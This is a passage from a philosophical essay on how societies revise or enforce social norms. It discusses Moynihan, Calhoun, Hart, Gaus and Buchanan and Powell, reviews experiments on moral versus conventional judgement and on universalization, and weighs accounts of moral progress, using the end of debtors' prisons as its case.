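The sociologist and US senator Moynihan (1993), in *Defining Deviancy Down*, objected that Durkheim had never considered that a society could have too much crime. Moynihan built on *Wayward Puritans* (1965), a study of seventeenth-century Massachusetts by the sociologist Kai Erikson, who argued that a community recognises a fairly constant amount of deviance, roughly what its courts and jails can handle. Moynihan inferred that if deviance rises above this amount, people will redefine some of it as normal. He thought Americans had been doing so for a generation.

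One of Moynihan's examples was mental illness. New York State's mental hospitals had 93,314 adult residents in 1955 and 11,363 in August 1992. Reformers had planned 2,000 community centres across the country, but only about 482 received federal construction funds. Some former patients slept in doorways, and the public came to describe the homeless as people who lacked affordable housing. Another was murder. The killing of seven gangsters in Chicago in 1929 shocked the nation, but by 1992 Los Angeles had 14 deaths on an average August weekend, and Moynihan saw little sign of outrage.

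The objection misreads Durkheim. He wrote that an unusually high crime rate is undoubtedly morbid, and that crime is normal only up to a certain level for each type of society. But he said only that it was perhaps not impossible to determine this level, so Moynihan was right that no one can tell from the theory when there is too much crime.

A more serious difficulty is that Moynihan grouped very different things together. Murder is not an experiment in living, and Mill's principle condemns it as firmly as Moynihan did. Nor is a psychotic patient discharged without care proposing a new norm. Moynihan also counted the growth of single-parent families as deviance, and had predicted in 1965 that it would bring a dramatic increase in crime. Crime did rise for many years, but between 1991 and 2000 the American murder rate fell by more than 40 per cent while the share of births outside marriage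 kept rising. Many things affect crime, including the country's prison building at the time, but a society can evidently relax one norm while violence declines.

According to the summary in *Is Crime Always Functional?* (1998), Moynihan also thought society was defining some relatively harmless behaviour as deviant while tolerating more serious crime. Mill could have agreed with that complaint, since it is about enforcing the wrong norms rather than too few.

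Most norm-breaking isn't meant as an experiment; a man who pushes to the front of a queue doesn't care what anyone learns from it. Mill expected only a few people to discover practices worth copying, but he thought they would appear only where everyone was free to be different. The case for tolerating the rest is that people lose very little by tolerating a harmless oddity that turns out to be worthless, but if they suppress a valuable one, they may never learn what they missed. When dissenters' failures do little harm, tolerance can be worthwhile even if dissenters are seldom right.

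Failed experiments with new norms can harm people other than the dissenter. When parents try a new form of family, for example, their children haven't chosen it. Moynihan cited a 1991 study by Deborah Dawson of the National Institutes of Health, who tested whether the children of single parents did worse because they were ashamed of being different. If so, the effect should have shrunk in the 1980s, when such families became much more common. It did not, and Dawson concluded that the problems came from the families' circumstances rather than the stigma. Poverty might explain part of the result, but the method helps to separate the harm a practice does from the harm done by the norm against it.

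Mill could reply that his principle never protected people who harm their children. He thought it a moral crime to have a child without a fair prospect of feeding and educating it. But family life, work and religion nearly always affect people who did not agree to the experiment, so this reply could leave little conduct protected. Mill tried to prevent that by allowing society to interfere only when conduct breaks a definite obligation to particular people or causes a definite risk of damage. Conduct that only offends others, or sets an example they dislike, remains protected.

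Rawls observed that if many groups with equally good cases for disobedience all disobeyed at once, the disorder might undermine a just constitution. He thought they should coordinate to limit the total amount of disobedience, but informal dissenters often don't know of one another, so they would find that hard.

### Blame while a norm is changing

As a new norm gains support, the people who once suffered sanctions begin to impose them, often for conduct that was acceptable a few years earlier. Calhoun (1989), in *Responsibility and reproach*, asked how to treat people who take part in a wrong that their society regards as normal. Suppose a manager calls the women in his office "girls", as all his colleagues do. He has little chance of learning that this is wrong, because hardly anyone around him thinks it is. On Calhoun's account he is not blameworthy, though it may still be reasonable to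 reproach him.

Question Journal's *Should we blame wrongdoers who are merely conforming to widespread social practices?* (2019) explains that Calhoun's reasons concern the effect of excuses. When everyone knows that lying is wrong, a friend can excuse a particular lie without casting doubt on the rule. In what she calls an abnormal moral context, only a minority recognises the wrong, so an excuse sounds like permission. The excuse that everybody does it applies to everybody, so nobody questions the practice. Excusing the manager also suggests that he couldn't have done otherwise. Reproach can teach him the standard and give him a reason to change, and it treats him as capable of changing.

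The manager might fairly complain that he is being made an example of when he was not at fault. Calhoun left open whether blame is always the right response. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams was less inclined to excuse people like him. According to Benson's *Culture and Responsibility*, she argued that ignorance that seems imposed by a culture may in fact be chosen. Piovarchy takes a middle position in *Blame in the Aftermath of Excused Wrongdoing*, arguing that people with a valid excuse can still acquire duties to improve themselves and make reparations. The manager might therefore owe his colleagues an apology and a change of habit, even if he did not deserve blame.

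Van Schoelandt (2018), in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect one another to recognise a justified demand. A shared social norm can make that expectation reasonable, but a moral principle that somebody has worked out independently of any practice usually can't, however sound it is.

Van Schoelandt's example of a norm in transition comes from academic philosophy. In 2017, critics signed an open letter asking the journal *Hypatia* to retract an article by Rebecca Tuvel, partly because she had mentioned in brackets the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman. Tuvel's argument supported transgender people. He finds it highly plausible that she did not realise that a very new norm against using such names ruled out even a passing mention.

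Calhoun and Van Schoelandt can both be right about many such cases, because we can tell someone he has done wrong without resenting him. Once a colleague has objected to "girls", the manager can no longer say that he has never heard the objection. Reproach thus helps create the common knowledge that resentment requires. But he may understand the demand and still reasonably doubt that it is justified. Van Schoelandt's requirement that the demand be justified also protects dissenters. Socrates knew what Athens demanded of him, but on this account his knowing wasn't enough to make the Athenians' resentment fitting.

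The condition seems too strict for the worst wrongs. If a slaveholder's whole society approved of slavery, the condition seems to imply that the people he enslaved could not fittingly resent him. Van Schoelandt responds to similar cases, such as murder, by arguing that the wrongdoer usually knows the demand or reasonably should, unless something like severe mental illness or intense indoctrination prevents it. How much a slaveholder should have known is the kind of question Calhoun and Moody-Adams disagree about. But once abolitionists were publishing pamphlets and petitioning legislatures, he could hardly claim to be unaware of the demand.

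## Which norms may be revised and which should be enforced

Devlin and Mill both thought a society should enforce some norms and leave others to the individual, though they disagreed about many cases. On the sorting view, this is the right approach because norms differ in kind, and a society that can tell the kinds apart can protect dissenters like Lucy Stone without also protecting thieves.

The view is useful only if someone can tell which norms may be revised and which should be enforced. Philosophers have mostly proposed four criteria: harm to others, the survival of society, the reasons of the people who must obey, and whether anything justifies the norm at all.

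### Four ways to draw the line

Harm is the criterion most people try first, and it easily settles the cases of Stone and the thief, but people disagree about what does harm. In a study published in 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Hindus thought this seriously wrong, while Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that the Hindus believed fish excites the sexual appetite, so the widow might sleep with someone, offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Anyone who believes this can sincerely claim that forbidding her to eat fish prevents harm.

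Schein and Gray argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people perceive harm intuitively and as a matter of degree, rather than working it out from objective facts. If they are right, a majority can find some harm in almost any conduct it dislikes. A defender of the criterion can reply that only harm backed by good evidence should count. That standard leaves the widow free, but people sometimes do harm before there is good evidence of it. The woman who smoked at her desk in the 1960s was endangering her colleagues before most of them had any reason to think so.

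In *The Concept of Law*, Hart looked for rules that no society could do without, starting from a few facts about people. They can easily injure one another, and nobody is strong enough to be safe from the rest, since everyone has to sleep. They care about others only to a limited extent. Food and shelter are scarce, and people are often tempted to put a quick gain ahead of a lasting one. Given these facts and people's wish to survive, Hart concluded that any lasting society needs rules that restrict violence, some form of property, some way of making promises binding, and sanctions to reassure those who comply that others will not exploit them. He called these rules the minimum content of natural law. They depend on what people happen to be like, so the rule against assault would lose its main point if we had shells as hard as a crab's.

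This partly supplies the list that neither Hart nor Devlin gave in their debate. It explains why a commune that declared assault acceptable would not last. But the list is short, and a society can follow it while treating many of its members terribly. Hart admitted that a society can survive if it protects only some of the people in it, as slave-owning societies did. The list also doesn't specify what form the rules must take. Every society needs some rules about property, but a dissenter who refuses to recognise private ownership of land has not necessarily attacked anything essential.

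In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that one person is entitled to demand that another obey a rule only if the rule is publicly justified. This means that everyone subject to the rule has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it rather than have no rule on the matter, even if they don't think it is the best rule.

Suppose a nurse and a student live on either side of a thin wall. The nurse's first choice is silence all day, followed by silence after ten, silence after midnight, and no rule. The student's first choice is silence after midnight, followed by silence after ten, no rule, and silence all day. The student would rather have no rule than silence all day, so that option is out. Both neighbours prefer either of the other two rules to no rule, but they disagree about which is better, so both remain. Gaus would accept whichever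 of the two the residents have settled on. If they have settled on midnight, the nurse may campaign for ten o'clock, but she has no authority to demand silence at eleven.

Gaus added that people must generally follow a rule before it has authority. Therefore, even if a reformer's rule is better, it does not bind her neighbours until it has become a norm. Van Schoelandt holds a similar view about resentment.

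Public justification condemns slavery, which Hart's list permits, because enslaved people have every reason to prefer no rule to one that makes them property. But it also gives everyone a veto. A second student who would rather have noise at all hours than any curfew could free the whole building from its obligations. Gaus limited the veto by counting only the reasons a person would reach after a fair amount of sound thinking. That does not help when the victims of the conduct have no standards of their own to reason from and so cannot take part. Someone who enjoys watching dogs attack a bear, and sees nothing bad in an animal's pain, may have sufficient reason by his own standards to prefer no rule. Most people would want to enforce a norm against bear-baiting, but Gaus's criterion does not seem to allow it.

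### Norms that nothing justifies

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell ask which norms a society should drop. They call a norm a surplus moral constraint if people wrongly believe that morality requires it. Their examples include norms against premarital sex, interracial marriage and lending money at interest. They use the term proper de-moralization for cases where people rightly stop regarding such conduct as wrong, and they count this change as moral progress.

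A surplus constraint can persist after all outside penalties have ended. A gay man who has absorbed the norm against homosexuality may deny himself a partner long after his country has repealed the law and his neighbours have stopped caring. Mill's principle limits what other people may do to him, so it cannot help him much, and he will be free only when he stops believing in the norm.

Buchanan and Powell warn that dropping a norm is progress only if the norm is invalid, even when dropping it leaves people freer. Under the Nazis, for example, many ordinary Germans shed a valid constraint when they came to see conduct they had once thought immoral towards anyone as permissible, or even obligatory, towards Jews.

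Deciding which norms to revise and which to enforce therefore requires telling valid norms from invalid ones. An obvious test is whether anybody can give a sound justification for keeping the norm, and whether there is a good reason to abandon it. Buchanan and Powell accept only justifications that ultimately appeal to the freedom and welfare of individuals, so tradition and religious authority are not enough. A norm's history can add to the doubt. For example, herding peoples in places without effective law enforcement developed norms of violent retaliation for insults, which deterred thieves, but where there are police, the same norms mainly get people killed.

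But the obvious test can fail. Buchanan and Powell give the example of a society that stigmatises unmarried women who have children. The stigma is cruel to these women and looks like a surplus constraint. Yet if the society gives them no support, and many poor women have no prospect of a marriage that would improve their lives, the norm might leave women as a whole better off in the long run. Finding out would require predicting what would happen without the norm, and such predictions are highly disputable.

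Conservatives often take this kind of difficulty as a reason to leave old norms alone. They compare society to a seamless web, in which cutting one thread may unravel the rest. Hart had rejected a similar picture in Devlin's work, and Buchanan and Powell also argue from evolutionary theory that the comparison cannot be right. Selection can improve a feature of an animal only if the feature can change without disrupting everything else, and the same holds for customs. If every norm depended on every other, no society could have adapted by small steps. A conservative who believes that customs hold the results of long trial and error must therefore accept that people can alter them piece by piece.

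The argument shows that some norms can change independently, but not which ones. Buchanan and Powell concede that dropping one norm may be safe only if people enforce another, and that nobody may know this beforehand. For instance, lending at interest may be harmless only where the law limits what lenders can seize from borrowers who default.

Buchanan and Powell recommend contained experiments. Some jurisdictions have legalised same-sex marriage before others, allowed marijuana only for medical use, or permitted doctor-assisted suicide under narrow conditions. In each case, other jurisdictions could watch the results before deciding, and those that had made the change could reverse it if it went badly. Where a norm causes horrific suffering and mainly benefits one group, Buchanan and Powell think people may condemn it without waiting for an experiment. Their examples are mostly changes in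 law, which apply only within a jurisdiction. Informal norms are harder to contain, since nobody can prevent people elsewhere from copying a practice before its results are known.

Even with trials, this criterion is less independent than the other three. Calling a norm surplus assumes that nothing justifies it, and that judgment has to rest on some other standard, such as harm or welfare. The criterion also applies only to existing norms. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) lists losing bad norms and gaining good ones as separate types of moral progress, and a test for surplus constraints is of little help in judging a proposal to add a new duty.

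### The criteria applied to four norms

To show how far the criteria agree, the table gives the verdict each one seems to support on four norms: the ban on theft, queueing, the old ban on lending at interest, and a duty to get vaccinated against a dangerous infectious disease. "Open" means the criterion gives no reason to enforce the norm.

| Norm | Harm to others | Minimum content | Public justification | Surplus constraint |
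|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on theft | Enforce: the owner loses | Enforce some ban, but the form of property is open | Enforce, if even the poorest do better with property rules than without | Keep |
| Queueing | Enforce mildly: those behind lose a few minutes | Open | Enforce: nearly everyone prefers it to a scramble | Keep |
| Ban on lending at interest | Open where both sides gain, enforce against ruinous loans | Open | Open: willing lenders and borrowers prefer no rule | Drop |
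| Duty to get vaccinated | Enforce if refusal puts others at risk | Open, unless the disease threatens the society's survival | Disputed: depends on which objections count | Keep while the disease is a danger |

The criteria agree about theft, which hardly anyone proposes to permit. But under Gaus's criterion of public justification, the ban's authority over a man who owns nothing and can find no work depends on what his society does for its poor, because he might do better if there were no property rules at all.

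Only Hart's minimum content leaves open whether to enforce queueing. Many societies have lasted without queues, so pushing in front does not threaten anyone's survival. That is a poor reason to allow it. Hart's list identifies the norms a society needs to survive, and it would be a mistake to treat all others as optional. A society has to decide how severely to enforce a norm as well as whether to enforce it. A glare and a remark are enough for someone who pushes in front, and nobody thinks he should go to prison.

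Whether charging interest is acceptable depends on the kind of loan. A miller who borrows at 5 per cent to buy machinery that returns 20 per cent gains from the loan, and so does the lender. A farmer whose harvest has failed might borrow 100 coins for food at 50 per cent a year. If the next two harvests also fail and he repays nothing, he owes 225 coins after two years. He agreed to the terms, but only because his family was hungry. A ban on interest might have prevented a good deal of misery in a village where most loans were like his, but in a commercial economy it mostly prevents productive investments like the miller's. Buchanan and Powell cite the argument that norms against lending for profit partly explain why the Middle East remained economically underdeveloped.

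So the ban may have been justified in one economy and unnecessary in another. Many countries now allow interest but limit the rate, which keeps the part of the old norm that protected the farmer. People should therefore apply the criteria to a precise rule in a particular setting. Otherwise, they could argue indefinitely about whether "the norm against usury" was valid, because each side has a different loan in mind.

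Vaccination divides the criteria most. Suppose that a person with a certain disease would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, she infects 15 × (1 − *p*) people on average, and an outbreak dies out when that number is below 1. So *p* must exceed 14/15, or about 93 per cent. In a town of 10,000 people where 9,600 are immune, one more refusal lowers the share from 96 per cent to 95.99 per cent, which makes almost no difference. Four hundred more refusals lower it to 92 per cent, and outbreaks can grow. (This assumes that the vaccine always works and that the townspeople mix evenly.)

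A single refusal may carry too little risk to justify coercion under the harm criterion. But refusals together can let the disease return, so the risk is serious when the criterion is applied to the practice of refusing. Mill wrote of a definite risk of damage to others, though he did not settle how to divide up a risk that hundreds of people create together.

The difficulty for public justification is the person who objects. If she objects because she believes a false rumour about the vaccine, Gaus would ask what she would think after some sound reasoning, and her objection might disappear. If she objects because her religion forbids the injection, more reasoning may not change her mind. She might still prefer the duty to an epidemic, but if she doesn't, the criterion would let her block a rule that protects everyone else. An exemption for her is the natural compromise, though exemptions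 are safe only while few people claim them.

A duty to get vaccinated can also expire, even if people were right to recognize it. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the general public no longer had a reason to accept the vaccine's side effects. A society that had decided permanently which norms to enforce would have kept vaccinating.

### Whether people sort norms this way themselves

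Some psychologists think that people draw a line of this sort, between moral rules and conventions, from early childhood. The American psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing the idea in the 1970s. He doubted the view of his predecessors Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg that young children make no such distinction and regard anything adults punish as wrong.

In Turiel's test, an experimenter tells a child a story about someone who breaks a rule, such as a boy who pushes another off a swing or a pupil who comes to school in pyjamas. The experimenter asks whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. She then asks the child to explain the answers. Turiel classed a judgement as moral if the child thought the act wrong whatever the authorities said and wherever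 it happened. He expected children to explain such judgements by pointing to harm, injustice or somebody's rights.

The children did roughly what Turiel predicted. They thought that pushing and hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher changed the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most children make this distinction by their fourth birthday, and calls the finding an overwhelming victory over Piaget and Kohlberg. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances*, a later study of children between two and a half and three and a half, found that their protests were stable for moral offences but not for breaches of convention. Royzman et al. (2011) call wrongs "socially transcendent" when people see them as largely independent of social rules.

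Nearly all the early studies used offences that a small child would recognise, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. This limits the support they seem to give the sorting view. If everyone already knows which rules an authority can change, a society could enforce the rest, but the studies tested this knowledge mostly with obvious cases.

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested judgements about harms from the adult world. They recruited 1,635 adults online and showed each of them one of nine pairs of scenarios. In one pair, an officer on a cargo ship finds a sailor drunk when he should be on watch, waits until he is sober, and gives him five lashes with a whip. One version takes place 300 years ago, when almost everyone thought whipping was an appropriate punishment, and the other in 2004. If the rule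 against whipping were moral in Turiel's sense, the date should not matter. Yet many participants thought whipping was acceptable 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11 per cent accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent accepted in the American South.

Six other pairs tested whether permission from an authority made a harmful act acceptable. In one, a primary school teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. In another, a sergeant physically abuses elite soldiers during a mock interrogation that is part of their training. These are the shares of participants who thought each act was OK:

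| Act | When an authority had not forbidden it | When an authority had forbidden it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission affected participants' judgments in every pair, including hair-pulling, which is as childish as any offence Turiel used. But in four of the six pairs, most participants rejected the act even when no authority had forbidden it. So the results count against the claim that everyone treats harmful acts as wrong regardless of authority, but are compatible with the claim that many people do.

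The results also have other possible explanations. A teacher who spanks a pupil against her principal's orders breaks two rules, and some participants may have objected mainly to the disobedience. A person who says that whipping was OK 300 years ago may only be excusing the officer because he could not have known better, rather than approving of the whipping. The order of the scenarios affected the answers in most pairs, and Kelly and colleagues were not sure how to interpret this. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised the study on several grounds, and three of its authors, Stich, Fessler and Kelly, replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Fessler and colleagues (2015) studied several societies and again found that judgements of serious harms often departed from Turiel's pattern, but researchers have disputed that study too.

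Other critics doubt the second half of Turiel's claim, that people regard harmless offences as matters of convention. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were disgusting but apparently harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, said such acts were wrong in any country. Haidt did not ask whether permission would make a difference, so this was not quite Turiel's test. Berniūnas and his colleagues (2016, 2020) did ask, and also checked whether participants thought anyone had suffered. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence across cultures does not yet settle the matter.

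### What if everyone did that?

Turiel's test applies only when a rule already exists, but people also have to judge conduct that no rule covers. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studies one way they do this. When a friend picks flowers in a public park, we may ask her what would happen if everyone did that. Taken literally, this test would make it wrong to become a dentist, since a society of only dentists would starve. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Few people want to be dentists, so no harm results if everyone feels free to become one.

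They tested this with a story about a lake where twenty holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in it. In the other, they would all like to use it, but each has decided not to for fear of harming the stock. John's catch does no damage in either case, and there is no rule against the hook. Yet 76 per cent of participants thought it acceptable for John to use the hook when nobody else was interested, and only 44 per cent thought so when everyone was.

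In a second experiment, everyone was interested in using the hook, but the danger to the fish varied. When any number of people could use the hook safely, 93 per cent of participants accepted John's decision, compared with 51 per cent when more than five users would have destroyed the stock. The other holidaymakers abstained out of loyalty to traditional fishing in both versions, so participants were not simply copying the others' disapproval.

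Levine and colleagues express the idea in a formula. Let *U*(0) be how well things go for the group if nobody feels free to act, and *U*(*n*) how well they go if all *n* interested people do. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then

1 / (1 + e^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β)),

where τ measures how strongly the difference affects the judgement, and β how strict the person is when there is no difference. Take τ = 2 and β = −1.5 as an illustration. If universal freedom would cost the group nothing, the exponent is −1.5 and the probability is 82 per cent. If it would cost the group 1 unit, the exponent is 0.5 and the probability falls to 38 per cent.

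A third experiment makes it less likely that participants were simply annoyed with John for taking advantage of his neighbours' restraint. In this one, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. He doesn't fish, so he gains nothing from other people's restraint. Acceptance still fell, from 71 per cent when the others had no interest in the oil to 42 per cent when they did.

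But many people do not reason like this. When each participant judged six versions of the fishing story with different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent accepted John's decision every time and 18 per cent rejected it every time. The other 27 per cent changed their answers at about the point where the fish would start to die. Levine and colleagues also excluded many participants who failed the control questions, including half of those in this experiment. Their study of 191 children aged four to eleven gave a weaker result. Of the 180 who heard two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

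Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to break an established rule also separates some dissenters from people who merely cheat. Nothing terrible would have happened if every wife who wanted to keep her own surname had felt free to do so, but the lunch counter would have closed if every customer who wanted a free lunch had felt free to leave without paying. The same question resolves part of the puzzle about vaccination, because one refusal, like one hook, is harmless by itself.

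But this method requires people to imagine a world without the rule, which can be difficult. *How do People Universalize?* considers someone who cuts into a queue. To judge him by this method, an observer has to picture a crowd in which nobody respects the queue and each person plans a route to the counter while guessing what the others will do. The study simulates such crowds to find which simulation best matches the judgements of real observers. Some of the simulated people use quick rules of thumb, while others search through many possible moves. They also differ in how many steps of "she thinks that I think" they can follow. Queuing is one of the simplest norms, and few observers could picture a world without marriage in the same detail.

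### From how people judge to how they should

Even if further research vindicates Turiel and shows that people everywhere distinguish moral rules from conventions, that would not settle which norms a society should enforce. Calling a judgement "moral" can mean that it concerns morality rather than etiquette or taste, or that it is correct. Turiel's test can establish only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that researchers sometimes show that a judgement is moral rather than conventional and then write as if they had shown it to be correct.

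The fact that people regard a norm as moral is not enough reason to enforce it. People in Bhubaneswar seem to have judged the widow's eating fish as they would a moral violation, but that does not justify forbidding her to eat it. If Turiel had tested Devlin's man in the jury box in 1959, the man would probably have said that homosexual acts were wrong in any country and whatever Parliament decided. A society that enforced every norm its members regarded as moral would have kept the norm against homosexual acts, along with most of the norms that dissenters have gone to prison for breaking, since people seldom imprison anyone over a rule they regard as a mere convention.

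It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a harmful practice as a mere convention. A white customer in Greensboro could regard separate seating as a local custom, like the opening hours, and nearly half of the participants in the spanking study thought it was acceptable for a teacher to hit a child if the school allowed it. People who see a harmful practice this way may feel no urgency to change it.

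The distinction between conventions and moral norms matters more for how a norm can change than for whether it should. An authority can change a convention by announcement. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in September 1967, drivers complied overnight. Parliament changed the law on homosexuality in England and Wales the same year, but many people there went on disapproving of it for decades.

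## Telling moral progress from mere change

Most people in England probably regard the change in attitudes to homosexuality since 1967 as moral progress, but someone who still held the views of Devlin's jury would call it decay. The dissent view needs some judgements of this kind to be correct. If norms changed as hat styles do, without ever improving, a society would have no moral errors for dissenters to reveal. People must also be able to recognise an improvement at least some of the time, or they will learn nothing from a dissenter who is right.

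### Four accounts of progress

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, so a society makes progress when its norms come closer to the truth. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that the central truth is that everyone's interests count equally. He thinks people discover this by reasoning, and that their moral concern has therefore spread from the tribe to the nation, to humanity and partly to animals. But a widening circle of concern doesn't explain every change that realists call progress. Michael Huemer, another realist, gives the end of duelling as an example. The gentlemen who fought duels were already inside the circle, and widening it would have meant letting women and children duel too, not ending the practice.

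The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* explains that Thomas Nagel divides moral truths by whether people could always have discovered them through reasoning. People could have recognized at any time that slavery was wrong by thinking about how they would want others to treat them. But the case for freedom of religion became available only after people had developed modern ideas about the individual and the state, so a feudal lord could not have reached it however well he reasoned.

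Philip Kitcher's functional account, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), does not rely on moral truths of this sort. Early humans lived in small groups under harsh conditions, and a group could break up if its members ignored one another's wishes. Kitcher calls such lapses altruism failures. Rules helped because a person who obeys a rule to share food behaves as if he cared about his neighbour. Norms progress when they get better at solving such problems. Kitcher calls this "progress from" rather than "progress to", since people can fix what is wrong with their present arrangements without a final goal. For him, a situation is a moral problem, at least at first sight, if somebody resents it. A solution is justified if everyone affected would accept it in a conversation where they were fully informed and sympathetic to each other.

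The American pragmatist Richard Rorty also rejected any fixed goal, but he cared less about solving problems than about whom people notice. In the essay "Ethics Without Principles" (1999), he described moral progress as wider and wider sympathy. He thought novels and newspaper reports widened sympathy more than philosophical arguments did, and he did not claim that wider sympathy brought people closer to the truth.

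Buchanan and Powell think all these accounts are too simple. On their pluralist account, there are several kinds of moral progress, and nobody has managed to reduce them to one. People may comply better with valid norms, act from better motives, or drop unjustified norms. A functional account leaves some of this out. For example, a norm against tormenting stray dogs may be an improvement even if it solves no problem between people. Buchanan and Powell also regard their list as provisional, because people have often been wrong about morality and are probably still wrong about some of it.

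A change counts as moral progress in the strong sense only if people brought it about at least partly by using or improving their moral capacities. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, give the example of a tyrant who dies of cancer, which is good for his subjects but not moral progress. The long fall in European murder rates since about 1450 may be a similar case, if it happened mainly because governments became better at keeping the peace. Other philosophers use a broader definition and count any morally welcome change.

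### The end of prison for debt

In 1824 a creditor had Charles Dickens's father locked up in the Marshalsea, a London prison, over a debt of about £40. Parliament ended most imprisonment for debt in 1869, and American states had passed their own bans over the preceding decades. These reforms can count as progress under all four accounts, but for different reasons.

An economic study, *Debtors' Prisons in America*, argues that these prisons mainly served to deter borrowers from defaulting while hiding what they owned. Suppose a shopkeeper owes 100 coins and says he has only 20. If he has buried another 80 in the garden, the threat of prison may persuade him to dig them up. If he is telling the truth, prison gets the lender nothing and stops the shopkeeper from earning. Prison is also expensive, so lenders had reason to want a cheaper way of finding out what borrowers had. The study found that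 states where publishing developed sooner, which helped information circulate, were more likely to ban imprisonment for debt early.

On the functional account, the bans were progress because they kept lending possible with less suffering. But that judgment depends on the date. In a town where lenders had no other way to discover hidden assets, a ban might have ended most lending, and poor borrowers might have resented that more than the prison. A realist who believes it is unjust to punish people for what they cannot help would say that jailing an honest bankrupt was as unjust in 1700 as in 1869. On this view, newspapers only made an existing injustice easier to end.

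On Rorty's account, whether the bans on imprisoning debtors were moral progress depends on whether people's sympathy widened. Dickens set much of *Little Dorrit* (1857) in the Marshalsea, a debtors' prison, and readers who wept over it may have come to see debtors as people like themselves. But if legislators wanted only a cheaper way to collect debts, nobody's sympathy had widened, and Rorty's account gives no reason to call the bans moral progress, however glad the debtors were. Buchanan and Powell's condition, that people must use their moral capacities, leads to much the same conclusion. If people did use them, the bans involved more than one kind of progress on the pluralist account. People stopped treating an honest failure to pay as an offence. They also distinguished unlucky borrowers from fraudsters, which made the rule kinder and improved their concept of responsibility.

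So the accounts agree about 1869 but not about 1700 or whether motives matter. The link between publishing and early bans fits the functional account well, but it doesn't rule out Rorty's, because the presses that printed news about borrowers also printed novels.

The change is also less complete than the word "abolition" suggests. According to an essay in Boston Review, some Americans still go to jail because they missed a court hearing about a debt or cannot pay fines and court fees. Creditors can no longer have people jailed just for owing them money, but the practical difference for poor debtors may be small.

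### Judging the past by the norms that won

The circularity objection is that each generation judges the past by the norms that prevailed, and so is bound to find that things have improved. Everyone who now approves of closing the Marshalsea debtors' prison grew up after it closed. A London merchant of 1750 might have seen the closure as a victory for people who don't keep their word. The philosopher Charles Larmore calls stories of progress instruments of "self-congratulation". Jesse Prinz, a moral relativist, thinks that what people call moral progress is only conversion from one set of values to another, and that it looks like progress because any set of values is good by its own standards.

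Suppose a country is divided over a norm, and its children will grow up approving of whichever side wins. Fifty years later, a pollster finds that 90 per cent of adults regard the outcome as progress. She would have found the same 90 per cent if the other side had won, so her poll is no evidence that the right side won.

Starting from agreed examples of progress doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Dale Jamieson argues that any plausible measure of progress must count respect for nature, the abolition of slavery and war, and the reduction of poverty as progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concedes that his list may reflect the liberal culture he lives in.

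One reply is to make only local comparisons. Sauer and colleagues report that many philosophers think it makes sense to ask whether a particular practice in a particular society has improved, but not whether humanity has. This avoids some impossible comparisons, such as weighing a gain in religious freedom in one century against a loss of neighbourliness in another. It also helps when supporters of the old and new norms share an aim. Lenders in 1830 wanted to recover their money, and if they recovered as much without the debtors' prison, they could call its closure an improvement by their own standards. But if the two sides disagree about aims, a local comparison is as circular as a global one. Someone who thinks default is a sin deserving punishment, for example, would not accept a good rate of recovery as proof of improvement.

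A second reply is that a change is probably an improvement if it resulted from people correcting a factual error. Buchanan and Powell describe how unjust norms can protect the errors that support them. If a society bars women from all but the most basic schooling, few women will display much learning, and everyday experience will seem to confirm that they are incapable of it. Once girls go to school, their examination results show that this belief is false, even by the standards of a man who dislikes the idea of educating them.

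Inequality can also stop people noticing what others feel. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's account of a letter that a French aristocrat wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She writes as a loving grandmother, then remarks that after a local tax protest the authorities broke the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She thinks this is a fine example that should teach people to respect their governors and not throw stones into their gardens. She knew the facts, in a sense, but she seems to have had no dealings with these neighbours in which they could answer her back.

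I think this second reply is the best of the three, but it covers only part of morality. Someone who enjoys bear-baiting, for example, may already know how much pain the bear is in. The reply also risks a new circularity. Buchanan and Powell argue that people can best judge whether the spread of human rights is progress where those rights are already partly in force. An aristocrat could object that this reserves the judgement for people who already disagree with him. The answer has to be that schooling and free speech produce evidence he can check. This answer is more convincing for beliefs about people's abilities than for beliefs about what they deserve.

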